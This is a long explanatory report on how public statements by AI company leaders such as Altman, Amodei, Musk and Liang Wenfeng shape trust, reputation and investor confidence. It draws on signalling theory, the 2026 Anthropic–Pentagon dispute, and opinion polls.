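# How AI Company Leaders' Public Statements Affect Trust, Reputation and Investor Confidence

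## AI companies' leaders, their audiences and what trust means

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its leaders sell software like other technology executives, but they also make public claims about matters well outside ordinary business, such as whether AI could escape human control, how it will affect employment and how soon it will outperform the best scientists. Outsiders can check few of these claims when they hear them. Customers, investors, officials and the general public still have to decide how far to rely on the companies, and the leaders' statements are much of the evidence they have.

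### Companies and speakers

As of December 2026, these are the labs whose leaders matter most to the subject:

| Company | Main public speakers | Ownership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Sam Altman, chief executive; Sarah Friar, finance chief | Private |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, president; Jack Clark, head of public benefit | Listed |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | Demis Hassabis, chief executive | Part of Alphabet, which is listed |
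| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive; Alexandr Wang, head of AI | Listed |
| xAI (Grok) | Elon Musk | Part of SpaceX, which is listed |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder | Private |

Two of the listings are only months old. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, merged with xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. It trades on Nasdaq as SPCX, according to SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to US regulators. Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, compared with SpaceX's $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A listed company's share price changes throughout the trading day, so anyone can look up how it moved after a chief executive's remark, but it is harder to tell why it moved.

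The effect of a leader's statements on investors is harder to isolate when the lab is part of a larger group. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so a comment by Hassabis matters little by comparison. Grok is likewise one part of SpaceX's AI business, which also includes leases of computing capacity and the coding company Cursor. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $7.6 billion for that whole business.

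OpenAI is still private, and a nonprofit technically controls it. It was valued at $852 billion in June, when it filed confidentially with the US markets regulator for a possible initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September Altman told *Fortune* magazine that OpenAI would not list in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" and pointing to work on safety and alignment, which means making AI systems do what their makers intend (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). Fears of AI doomsday scenarios had grown in the preceding days, according to Berkowitz and Phifer (2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

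Safety may well be the whole reason. But O'Brien had also quoted an analyst who thought OpenAI was losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic, and a company losing its lead might also have commercial reasons to wait. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered most, and people listening to these leaders often face the same uncertainty.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. Its first round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Jiemian (界面新闻). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, more than any other contributor.

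### Channels and audiences

A leader who writes an essay controls every word and takes no questions. Amodei published one in September 2026, arguing that companies must slow the advance of their most powerful models so that safety work can catch up. Altman made a similar case the same weekend in a filmed interview, where an editor could press him. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) compared the two and noted that both men were still competing to build stronger systems, and that Amodei's proposed limits depended on the whole industry acting together. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026) reported that later that month both urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI. Their broad message to heads of government was much the same as their message to the public.

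Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, so leaders risk more when they testify, as Altman did before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. By contrast, a social media post takes seconds, and often no lawyer reads it first. Musk makes many of his public statements this way on X, a platform his own company owns.

Companies that sell shares also communicate through prospectuses and earnings calls. A prospectus is a legal document that describes the company and its risks to buyers of its shares. In the US, it is part of a filing called the S-1. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), dated 20 May, lists Musk on its cover as chief executive, alongside two outside law firms. On earnings calls, executives present quarterly results. Musk presented SpaceX's third-quarter results on a live video stream open to shareholders and fans.

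These channels developed for different audiences. Customers want to know whether the product will work next year and what the terms will be. Investors care about growth and cost, staff about whether the work is worth doing, and governments about who controls the technology. But these groups overlap. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of its offered shares for private individuals, some of whom presumably also use Claude at work and vote.

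Internal messages also reach the press. When OpenAI announced its confidential filing in June, it began its statement with, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." That same week Altman wrote to staff that he expected a listing "within the next year", and the press had the message within days, as The News International's *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year* (2026) shows. In August the press also reported Friar's remarks to employees. She was aiming for 2027, possibly sooner if growth stayed strong, and told them not to worry about Anthropic's timetable, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*. OpenAI executives who write to staff about money should probably assume that investors will read it.

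Remarks made to investors can spread just as widely. In late 2025 a friendly technology investor asked Altman how OpenAI would pay for $1.4 trillion of spending commitments, and Altman bristled. Days later Friar suggested that the government should "backstop" AI investment, and Altman had to walk that back. In December 2025 a Semafor columnist argued that such mixed messages from several companies had contributed to the doubts behind steep falls in the shares of Oracle and the computing provider CoreWeave. The columnist did not try to separate the effect of the remarks from the effect of the spending itself.

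### How a staff memo reached everyone else

The clearest case of a message spreading beyond its intended audience began on Friday 27 February 2026. Anthropic had been negotiating a contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but the department wanted permission for "any lawful use". The talks collapsed, and the administration announced that it would remove Anthropic from all federal systems and designate it a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI had its own deal with the department.

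That day Amodei wrote to his staff. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", Altman's public statements "straight up lies" and OpenAI's employees "gullible". He also accused Altman of giving "dictator-style praise to Trump". Colleagues having a bad day would have taken the memo as a rallying cry, but it reached the press on 4 March.

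Each audience then found something in the memo that concerned them. Many of the OpenAI employees whom Amodei had insulted had signed open letters backing Anthropic's position, and people otherwise sympathetic to Anthropic objected on their behalf. Officials read the line about Trump. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the memo put the negotiations in jeopardy. Customers had reason to worry about the designation. Microsoft announced that its lawyers had studied the designation and that Claude could stay available to Microsoft's customers other than the department.

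Amodei answered all of them on 5 March in one public statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He told customers that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected, and he repeated that Anthropic would challenge it in court. He offered the military continued use of the models at nominal cost during a transition, for as long as the law allowed. He apologised for the tone of the memo, which he said was out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views", but he did not say which of its accusations, if any, he withdrew. He also mentioned productive conversations with the department over the previous several days. Nolan reported that Emil Michael, an under-secretary there, later posted on X that there was no active negotiation.

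The conciliatory version also drew criticism. In Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026), Mike Masnick called the statement grovelling and thought the leaked memo had been accurate, since OpenAI afterwards rewrote its contract. OpenAI itself conceded that the original deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Masnick is one opinion writer and may not represent the public, but his reaction shows that the wording most likely to calm the Pentagon disappointed a reader who had admired Anthropic for defying it.

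### Liang Wenfeng's silence

Speaking less often looks like one way for a leader to avoid the risks of speaking publicly. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) described Liang, who also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer Quant, as a longtime recluse with only a couple of photographs in circulation. Altman or Musk can say as much in a week as Liang did in two interviews, from May 2023 and July 2024, with an outlet belonging to the technology publisher 36Kr. The Chinese business journalist 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很"梁文锋*, pointed to those interviews as the fullest public record of Liang's thinking.

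Then in July 2026 a 42-page transcript spread across Chinese social media. It purported to record Liang talking to prospective investors for three hours and 44 minutes on 20 May. Speech-recognition software had produced the text, an AI system had tidied it, and the speakers were not identified. The news site Huxiu republished it as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026). Its editors warned that they had not heard the recording and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript. There is still decent evidence that it is real, because institutions that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for it to two reporters at China's National Business Daily. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026), the reporters' article, adds that DeepSeek did not answer their questions.

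In the transcript, Liang tells investors who are about to fund him that full commercialization is a long way off, and that discussing commercial plans in the past three years would have been a waste of time. His theme is "restraint", which covers open models, low prices and not rushing to win consumers. Feng presented the talk as a philosophy that suited a culture fond of humility and discipline. In Taiwan, TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) led with geopolitics, reporting Liang's claims that Huawei could be free of the American chipmaker Nvidia within a year and that only computing power separated China from the United States.

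Liang's reticence did not stop his words from reaching audiences he had not chosen. It probably made each remark more valuable, because there were so few. It also leaves less to check him against. Critics can compare Altman's years of dated, signed statements with events, but nobody can easily hold Liang to remarks he has never acknowledged.

### Trust, reputation and investor confidence

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, is the standard account of trust in management research. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Trust in this sense is different from taking a risk. People may upload medical records to a chatbot out of trust, but they also take such risks when they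 have no alternative or expect a court to punish any abuse.

How willing someone is to trust depends partly on the person, since some people trust strangers more readily than others do. The rest depends on how that person sees the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

Ability is competence in a particular domain, and it does not necessarily carry over to another. On SpaceX's first earnings call as a listed company, Musk said that its satellites may deliver "a majority of the world's internet" in less than ten years (NPR, *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth*, 2026). His record with rockets gives a listener some reason to take that seriously, but much less reason to believe that xAI can tell whether Grok is safe.

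Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do you good, apart from any profit in it. Liang's pricing could reflect either goodwill or self-interest. In the leaked transcript, he says that DeepSeek prices its models to recover its hardware costs in ten months, and that it could raise prices by half, or even double them, without losing much use. A customer might take this for goodwill. But Liang also says that the low price leaves outside firms unable to profit from running DeepSeek's open models themselves, and that restraint improves his odds of reaching human-level AI.

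Integrity, in the 1995 model, means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Anthropic held to its two exceptions and lost a government contract. Admirers saw a company keeping its word, while a senior Pentagon official saw a vendor trying to "insert itself into the chain of command". Both sides could agree that Anthropic was consistent, but only its admirers found the principle acceptable. Amodei's memo can be read in these terms too. He attacks Altman's integrity with the phrase "straight up lies" and OpenAI's benevolence with the charge that it "cared about placating employees" more than about preventing abuses, but neither criticism concerns OpenAI's ability to build good models.

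Mayer, Davis and Schoorman wrote about two parties inside an organisation who come to know each other. They expected integrity to matter most at the start and benevolence to matter more as the parties gained experience of each other. Most people never get to know the head of an AI lab, so they may stay at the early stage permanently, judging character from a distance. This extends the model in a way that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman did not test.

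People can also trust a model, its maker and the company's leader to different degrees. Someone can rely on a model's answers and doubt the company's promises about data, or respect a chief executive and wonder what the company will do once that person leaves. During the Pentagon dispute, the military was still using Claude to support operations, including in Iran, on the night Anthropic confirmed the designation, according to a source who spoke to Axios. Officials were evidently satisfied with the technology's ability while declaring its maker a risk, though they may simply have had no replacement ready. Among consumers, Amodei's stand won him admirers, and that goodwill extended to Claude, which gained a flood of new users.

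Reputation is the shared opinion that outsiders form of a company or person over time. It differs from trust, which is held by whoever is taking the risk. A regulator may know that a company has an excellent reputation and still refuse to rely on it. Reputation can also lead people to accept a claim without other evidence. 姚 suggested that many readers accepted a transcript with no recording behind it because it matched how they already expected Liang to talk, describing enormous goals while being very modest about himself.

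Investor confidence is narrower than trust or reputation. It means investors' willingness to fund or hold a company at a given price, and it is reflected in share prices, funding rounds and borrowing costs. Because price matters, an investor may buy shares in a company whose chief executive seems evasive, or sell shares in one whose chief executive they admire. Investor confidence can also differ from public feeling. Anthropic began trading at a value of about $1.5 trillion amid what AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) described as public anxiety that AI threatens lives and livelihoods.

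## Why a statement is believed or discounted

People who cannot check an AI company leader's claim can still ask why the leader made it. Economists have studied that question for half a century, mostly by looking at job applicants, sellers and lobbyists. Their reasoning applies fairly well to executives who warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that takes the speaker no money or effort to make and that nobody can check at the time. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). One party knows something the other doesn't and sends a message, and the other then takes an action that affects them both. There is no penalty for lying. How much the listener can learn depends on how closely the two parties' interests align.

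Suppose an official has to decide how strict a rule for AI should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The official wants the rule to match how dangerous the technology is, which only an executive knows. The executive wants it 0.1 stricter than that, perhaps because strict rules hurt smaller rivals more. If the official took precise reports at face value, an executive who saw a danger of 0.4 would report 0.5. The official can work this out, and so stops believing precise reports.

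The executive can still convey some information. Under the model's simplest assumptions, with every level of danger equally likely at the outset, the executive can credibly say "low", meaning anything from 0 to 0.3, or "high", meaning anything from 0.3 to 1. The official responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. An executive who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 would like a rule of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. The executive therefore does better by saying "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and gains nothing by lying. If the gap between the rules the two parties want grows to 0.25 or more, the official learns nothing from any message.

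Here, "high" covers a range more than twice as wide as "low" because the executive leans towards alarm. Reassurance is therefore more informative than alarm when the speaker gains by alarming people, and the reverse holds when the speaker gains by reassuring them.

Crawford and Sobel's speaker has only one listener. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons added another in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) and showed that speaking publicly can make a message more believable, because a lie that pleases one listener may hurt the speaker with the other. AI leaders often address two such audiences. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* argued that describing AI as dangerous suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps with fundraising but frightens consumers. Several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI, so a warning that could feed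 such a movement carries some risk for them.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is something a person would lose too much by doing or saying if they did not mean it. The idea comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which is about employers who cannot directly see how capable applicants are.

Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. Each year of education takes half a unit of effort and money for the able worker and a full unit for the less able one. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. The able worker enrols, because spending 0.75 raises the wage by 1. The less able worker does not, because the same raise would take 1.5. The employer can then tell the two apart by their education, even if it teaches them nothing useful.

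The diploma distinguishes the two workers only because the course costs one more than the other. If it had cost both 0.75, both would have enrolled. Similarly, an AI company's sacrifice is evidence that it believes its own warnings only if a company that did not believe them would have been unwilling to make the same sacrifice.

### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. The numbers in the example here are invented.

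A listener gives a danger 20% odds of being real. An executive would warn of it with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.6 if it is not, since warnings also bring attention and perhaps money. Imagine 1,000 such cases. The danger is real in 200 of them, and the executive warns in 180 of those. In the other 800 the executive warns 480 times. That makes 660 warnings, of which 180 are correct, or about 27%. As a formula:

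P(danger | warning) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

If speakers had to give up a lot of money to warn, fewer would do it. The probability of a warning might be 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.03 if it is not. The 1,000 cases would then produce 60 correct warnings and 24 false ones, and a listener's belief that the danger is real would rise to about 71% after a warning.

| What the listener observes (invented numbers) | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Belief afterwards, starting from 20% |
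| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A free warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| No warning, when warning is free | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6% |
| A warning that costs the speaker money | 0.3 | 0.03 | 71% |

The warning that requires a sacrifice is persuasive because executives are ten times as likely to give it when the danger is real as when it is not. For the warning that requires no sacrifice, they are only one and a half times as likely. When listeners expect executives to warn them whether or not the danger is real, silence changes their beliefs more than a warning does.

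The example assumes that the executive knows whether the danger is real. In practice, a warning that goes against the speaker's interests mostly shows that the speaker believes it, and sincere people can be wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, made this sort of objection in *Sam Altman says trust me* (September 2026). He pointed out that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war rest on known warheads and actual blasts, and called the comparable claims about AI "mere speculation". He was equally critical of reassurances from Altman and from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Marcus preferred Altman's answer of "You shouldn't" three years earlier, when a Bloomberg reporter asked why people should trust him.

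### Are the warnings marketing?

The argument over motives became widespread in May 2023, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed it. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among them.

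Signing that statement was close to pure cheap talk, because it was free, committed nobody to anything and made a claim nobody could check. Critics discounted it at once. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" that distracted from present harms such as exploited labour and stolen data. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to men shouting "hold me back!" before a fight, though he granted that most of them meant well. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, thought the statement had let people admit publicly to worries they had voiced only in private. Listeners also had less reason to suspect some signatories of warning for profit. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google weeks earlier.

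By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had far more money at stake, and investors expected both to go public. Altman and Amodei were calling for regulation and independent testing, and an Anthropic engineer named Jacob Coxon had just resigned with a public plea for a pause. For *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News, the Associated Press asked experts, analysts and former government evaluators what the companies stood to gain. They thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules while the government had none. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk pushed aside existing dangers, such as military AI systems that already kill people.

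Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, was blunter in a version of the same report, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026). He argued that the leading labs were courting investors, and that if they look like the safest bet, they can shut out smaller competitors: "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector."

Anthropic responded that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The pause is better evidence than a statement because OpenAI lost time against its rivals. But only OpenAI knows how much work stopped and how much that work would have earned.

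Altman himself had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" five months earlier. In April 2026 Anthropic had limited access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, to a small group of organisations because, it said, criminals could misuse it. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb, is about to drop it on your head, and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. The marketing columnist Rob Walker observed in Fast Company Middle East's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* that OpenAI released its own security tool not long after and restricted access to it.

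Altman was a competitor, and neither his remark nor the warnings he mocked required any sacrifice from the speaker. Restricting Mythos did require one, because Anthropic turned away customers. The restriction may also have benefited Anthropic, since scarcity attracts publicity and the chosen organisations presumably valued early access. OpenAI's own restriction is what one would expect if the danger were real, but also if Anthropic's marketing had worked.

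### The case for sincerity

Leaders of the largest technology companies have played down fears about AI, which is some evidence against the idea that fear helps sell it. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". In 2018 Jeff Bezos, who then ran Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Microsoft's Satya Nadella told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Later that year Huang, whose company makes most of the chips that train large models, compared the technology to a microwave oven. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg had tried in 2014 to get Musk to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

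There are exceptions. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the 2023 statement, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that year that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. But the general pattern has lasted. In August 2026 the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published *Anthropic创始人的"抽象"B面*, a translation of a report by the technology news outlet The Information. According to the report, the heads of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta had all recently criticised Amodei, directly or indirectly, saying that he held too much power, was too gloomy about AI, or exaggerated the dangers of open models.

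This record makes it hard to believe that the industry as a whole invented the danger to sell products. It is weaker evidence against Rolfes's claim, which concerned a narrower advantage. A lab that wants to be the safe choice can gain when people fear AI, while a company that sells chips or advertising to everybody gains when they are calm about it. Listeners who discount Amodei's alarm because his company may benefit from it should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason.

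Statements made before a leader had anything to sell are more useful for judging sincerity. In early 2015, about ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His emphasis changed as the company grew. In 2023, the year he signed the extinction statement, he also told an interviewer that he did not think "we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay did not mention extinction. By September 2026 he was warning again. Altman may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, or he may have adjusted to what each audience wanted. The 2015 post makes it unlikely that he made up the worry to promote ChatGPT.

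The best single piece of evidence about Amodei is a memo he wrote for Anthropic's staff in 2022, when the company had no product on general sale. The memo surfaced in court records that the *Washington Post* reported on in November 2026. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces the key passage, in which Amodei put the chance that AI would lead to "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity" at 20 to 30 percent. He added that truly capable AI seemed more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

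Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that three years later, when an interviewer asked him in public for the odds that AI would destroy humanity, he said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". His public answer was vaguer about the bad outcome, but the number falls in the middle of the private range. Someone who exaggerated for the cameras would probably have given his staff a lower figure. The memo wasn't meant to impress customers, investors or regulators, since none of them saw it for four years. He could still have had another motive, because a leader can use a grave mission to recruit people and make them work hard.

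Amodei has also turned down easier publicity. According to 凤凰网, a director suggested early in 2026 that Anthropic run an image campaign about AI's benefits, such as drug discovery, as Microsoft and Facebook had done in their heyday. Amodei refused on the spot because he thought the issue this time was closer to human survival. An executive who cared only about sales would have had little reason to refuse. Yet that summer Anthropic did use a warning as marketing, whether or not Amodei believed it. During the World Cup, it ran a television advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of tombstones, and told viewers that people had to ask hard questions about AI.

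Anthropic repeats the warning in its prospectus, telling investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). This adds little evidence that the warning is sincere, because investors can sue over a danger the company left out, which gives lawyers good reason to list every one.

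### How sincerity and self-interest can coexist

Amodei's stated strategy makes it hard to separate worry about AI from commercial interest, though both sides of this dispute tend to write as if a leader must be either worried or selling something. As Axios summarised it, he thinks a careful company should reach the most capable systems first, with safeguards in place, ahead of less careful rivals. If he believes this, raising $30 billion, as Anthropic did in February 2026, is part of making AI safe, but he would want the money even if he did not believe it.

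His September call for a slowdown works in a similar way. In the essay excerpted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he wrote that an extra "year or two" spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. That may well be true, and an industry-wide slowdown would also tend to keep the companies in their existing order at a time when Anthropic was near the front. The proposal would slow Anthropic's growth somewhat, but only if its rivals agreed to it.

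Steve Dowling, a former technology executive who co-hosts a podcast on corporate communication, said on a group call quoted by Axios that AI leaders' warnings about the technology were part fundraising, part justifying their companies' existence, part audience engagement and "probably a little part ego, too". Paul Keary, head of the consultancy Teneo, said some executives believe the warnings reflect genuine concern. Both explanations could be true of the same person. People who are frightened of AI are more likely than most to start a company devoted to making it safe, and they then need money to run it. Success may also make them more willing to believe those of their ideas that justify further growth.

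In the Bayes example, shared motives bring the two probabilities closer together. An insincere leader warns nearly as often as a sincere one, so a warning alone is weak evidence of sincerity. A leader's decisions are better evidence when belief and profit would lead to different choices.

### What refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans looks like such a decision. In statements quoted by Built In, a technology careers site, the company said that current models are not reliable enough for these weapons and that this surveillance violates Americans' fundamental rights.

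Anthropic's immediate loss was a $200 million contract it had signed in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract was small for a company that investors had just valued at $380 billion, but the supply chain risk designation threatened much more revenue. When Anthropic sued, its executives told the court that the government's action could cut 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*.

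The filings also gave particulars, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* set out:

- More than $500 million of expected yearly public-sector revenue could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether" if defence contractors cut ties.
- One partner switched from Claude to a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which ended hopes of more than $100 million in revenue.
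- The dispute disrupted talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million together.
- One customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million.
- More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion and doubt".

Anthropic produced these figures while asking a court for relief, so it had a strong incentive to stress the damage, and the largest figures are forecasts. But some contracts had already been paused or reduced, and Lockheed Martin's reaction suggests that the risk was real. Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier of AI models, and a customer that can replace Claude so easily has little reason to keep using it.

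Consumers reacted in the opposite way. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the US on Saturday 28 February, the day after the talks collapsed, and was the most popular across all phone systems by Monday, according to Sensor Tower data in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% that Saturday. ChatGPT's daily uninstall rate tripled after OpenAI announced its own military deal, according to The Online Citizen's *Claude stays No. 1 on US App Store* (2026).

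These figures measure a short-term reaction more than lasting trust. People risk nothing by downloading a free app or leaving a bad review, whereas the businesses that hesitated had contracts at stake. A tripled uninstall rate may also still be low. At the time, Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) described the long-term effect on Anthropic's business as unclear.

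Some investors worried that the refusal would harm the brand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business*. Others complained that Amodei would not listen to experienced technology figures even about a threat this serious, according to 凤凰网. Investors still kept buying. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion by June, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. The rise shows that the refusal was not ruinous, but none of it can safely be credited to the dispute, because Anthropic's sales were growing extremely fast, reportedly to $70 billion a year by August.

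A company without convictions might also have refused if it had foreseen the admiration, which makes the refusal weaker evidence of sincerity. In the invented example, raising the chance that an insincere speaker makes the sacrifice from 3% to 15% lowers the listener's final belief from 71% to 33%. But the surge in downloads came after the refusal, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic had counted on it. Anthropic also repeated its position after the administration announced the punishment, writing that Friday that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change it.

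This is good evidence that Anthropic meant its two limits, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is much weaker evidence that the company takes the risk of human extinction seriously, since someone could object to surveillance and unreliable weapons and still think talk of extinction absurd. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons also applied only to today's models, so it could accept such work later without contradicting itself.

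The same test applies to OpenAI. It signed a contract hours after a rival lost one, and later admitted that this looked opportunistic. But Axios reported that the department had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's. If so, OpenAI may have thought it was getting the same protections by agreement. The following Monday, it added an explicit ban on domestic surveillance of US citizens. Because this change came after the backlash, it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have insisted on otherwise.

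Anthropic was still facing consequences months later. In August a federal judge in California found one version of the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another version, based on a different law, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. A week later the press reported that Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that the government's actions and attitudes could lead to lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*).

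*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the appeals court majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security work. That fear makes sense only if Anthropic was serious about its limits.

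## What surveys and experiments show about public trust

Surveys measure public opinion more directly than contract cancellations or app downloads do. Most Americans have no contract with an AI company, and a week of downloads is poor evidence of what they think for the rest of the year. Polls show fairly clearly that attitudes to AI in general are mostly more negative than positive. Trust in particular leaders is much harder to measure because so many people have never heard of them, and it is harder still to tell whether a leader's statements changed anyone's mind.

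### Polls that name AI leaders

In August 2026 the research firm Generation Lab polled young Americans for the broadcaster CNBC. It named nine technology leaders and asked, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that a large majority chose "don't trust" for each leader. The sample was 1,088 people aged 18 to 34, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*.

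Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%. TechSpot reports 31% for Altman, 30% for Musk, 29% for Zuckerberg, 26% for Pichai and 24% for Amodei. Peter Thiel and Alex Karp, who run the military and data-analysis contractor Palantir, came last with 21% and 19%. In a sample this size, chance can move each figure by about three points, so the order of Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg could easily be due to chance. The seven-point gap between Altman and Amodei is less likely to be. Generation Lab did not ask about Hassabis or Liang.

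For each leader with published figures, "trust" and "don't trust" add up to about 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't say that they didn't know. Someone who had never heard of Amodei still had to choose one, and few people would say they trusted a stranger with AI.

There were probably many such people. In April 2026, the polling company Verasight gave 2,000 US adults the option of saying they were not familiar with a person, and half chose it for Amodei (*Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, 2026). Verasight published the corresponding figures for three other leaders in *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026) and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026). The last column of the table excludes respondents who were unfamiliar with the leader or neutral.

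| Leader | Trust him on AI (CNBC, ages 18–34) | Not familiar with him (Verasight, all adults) | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable, among people with a view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman | 31% | 31% | 18% | 28% | 39% |
| Musk | 30% | 2% | 34% | 47% | 42% |
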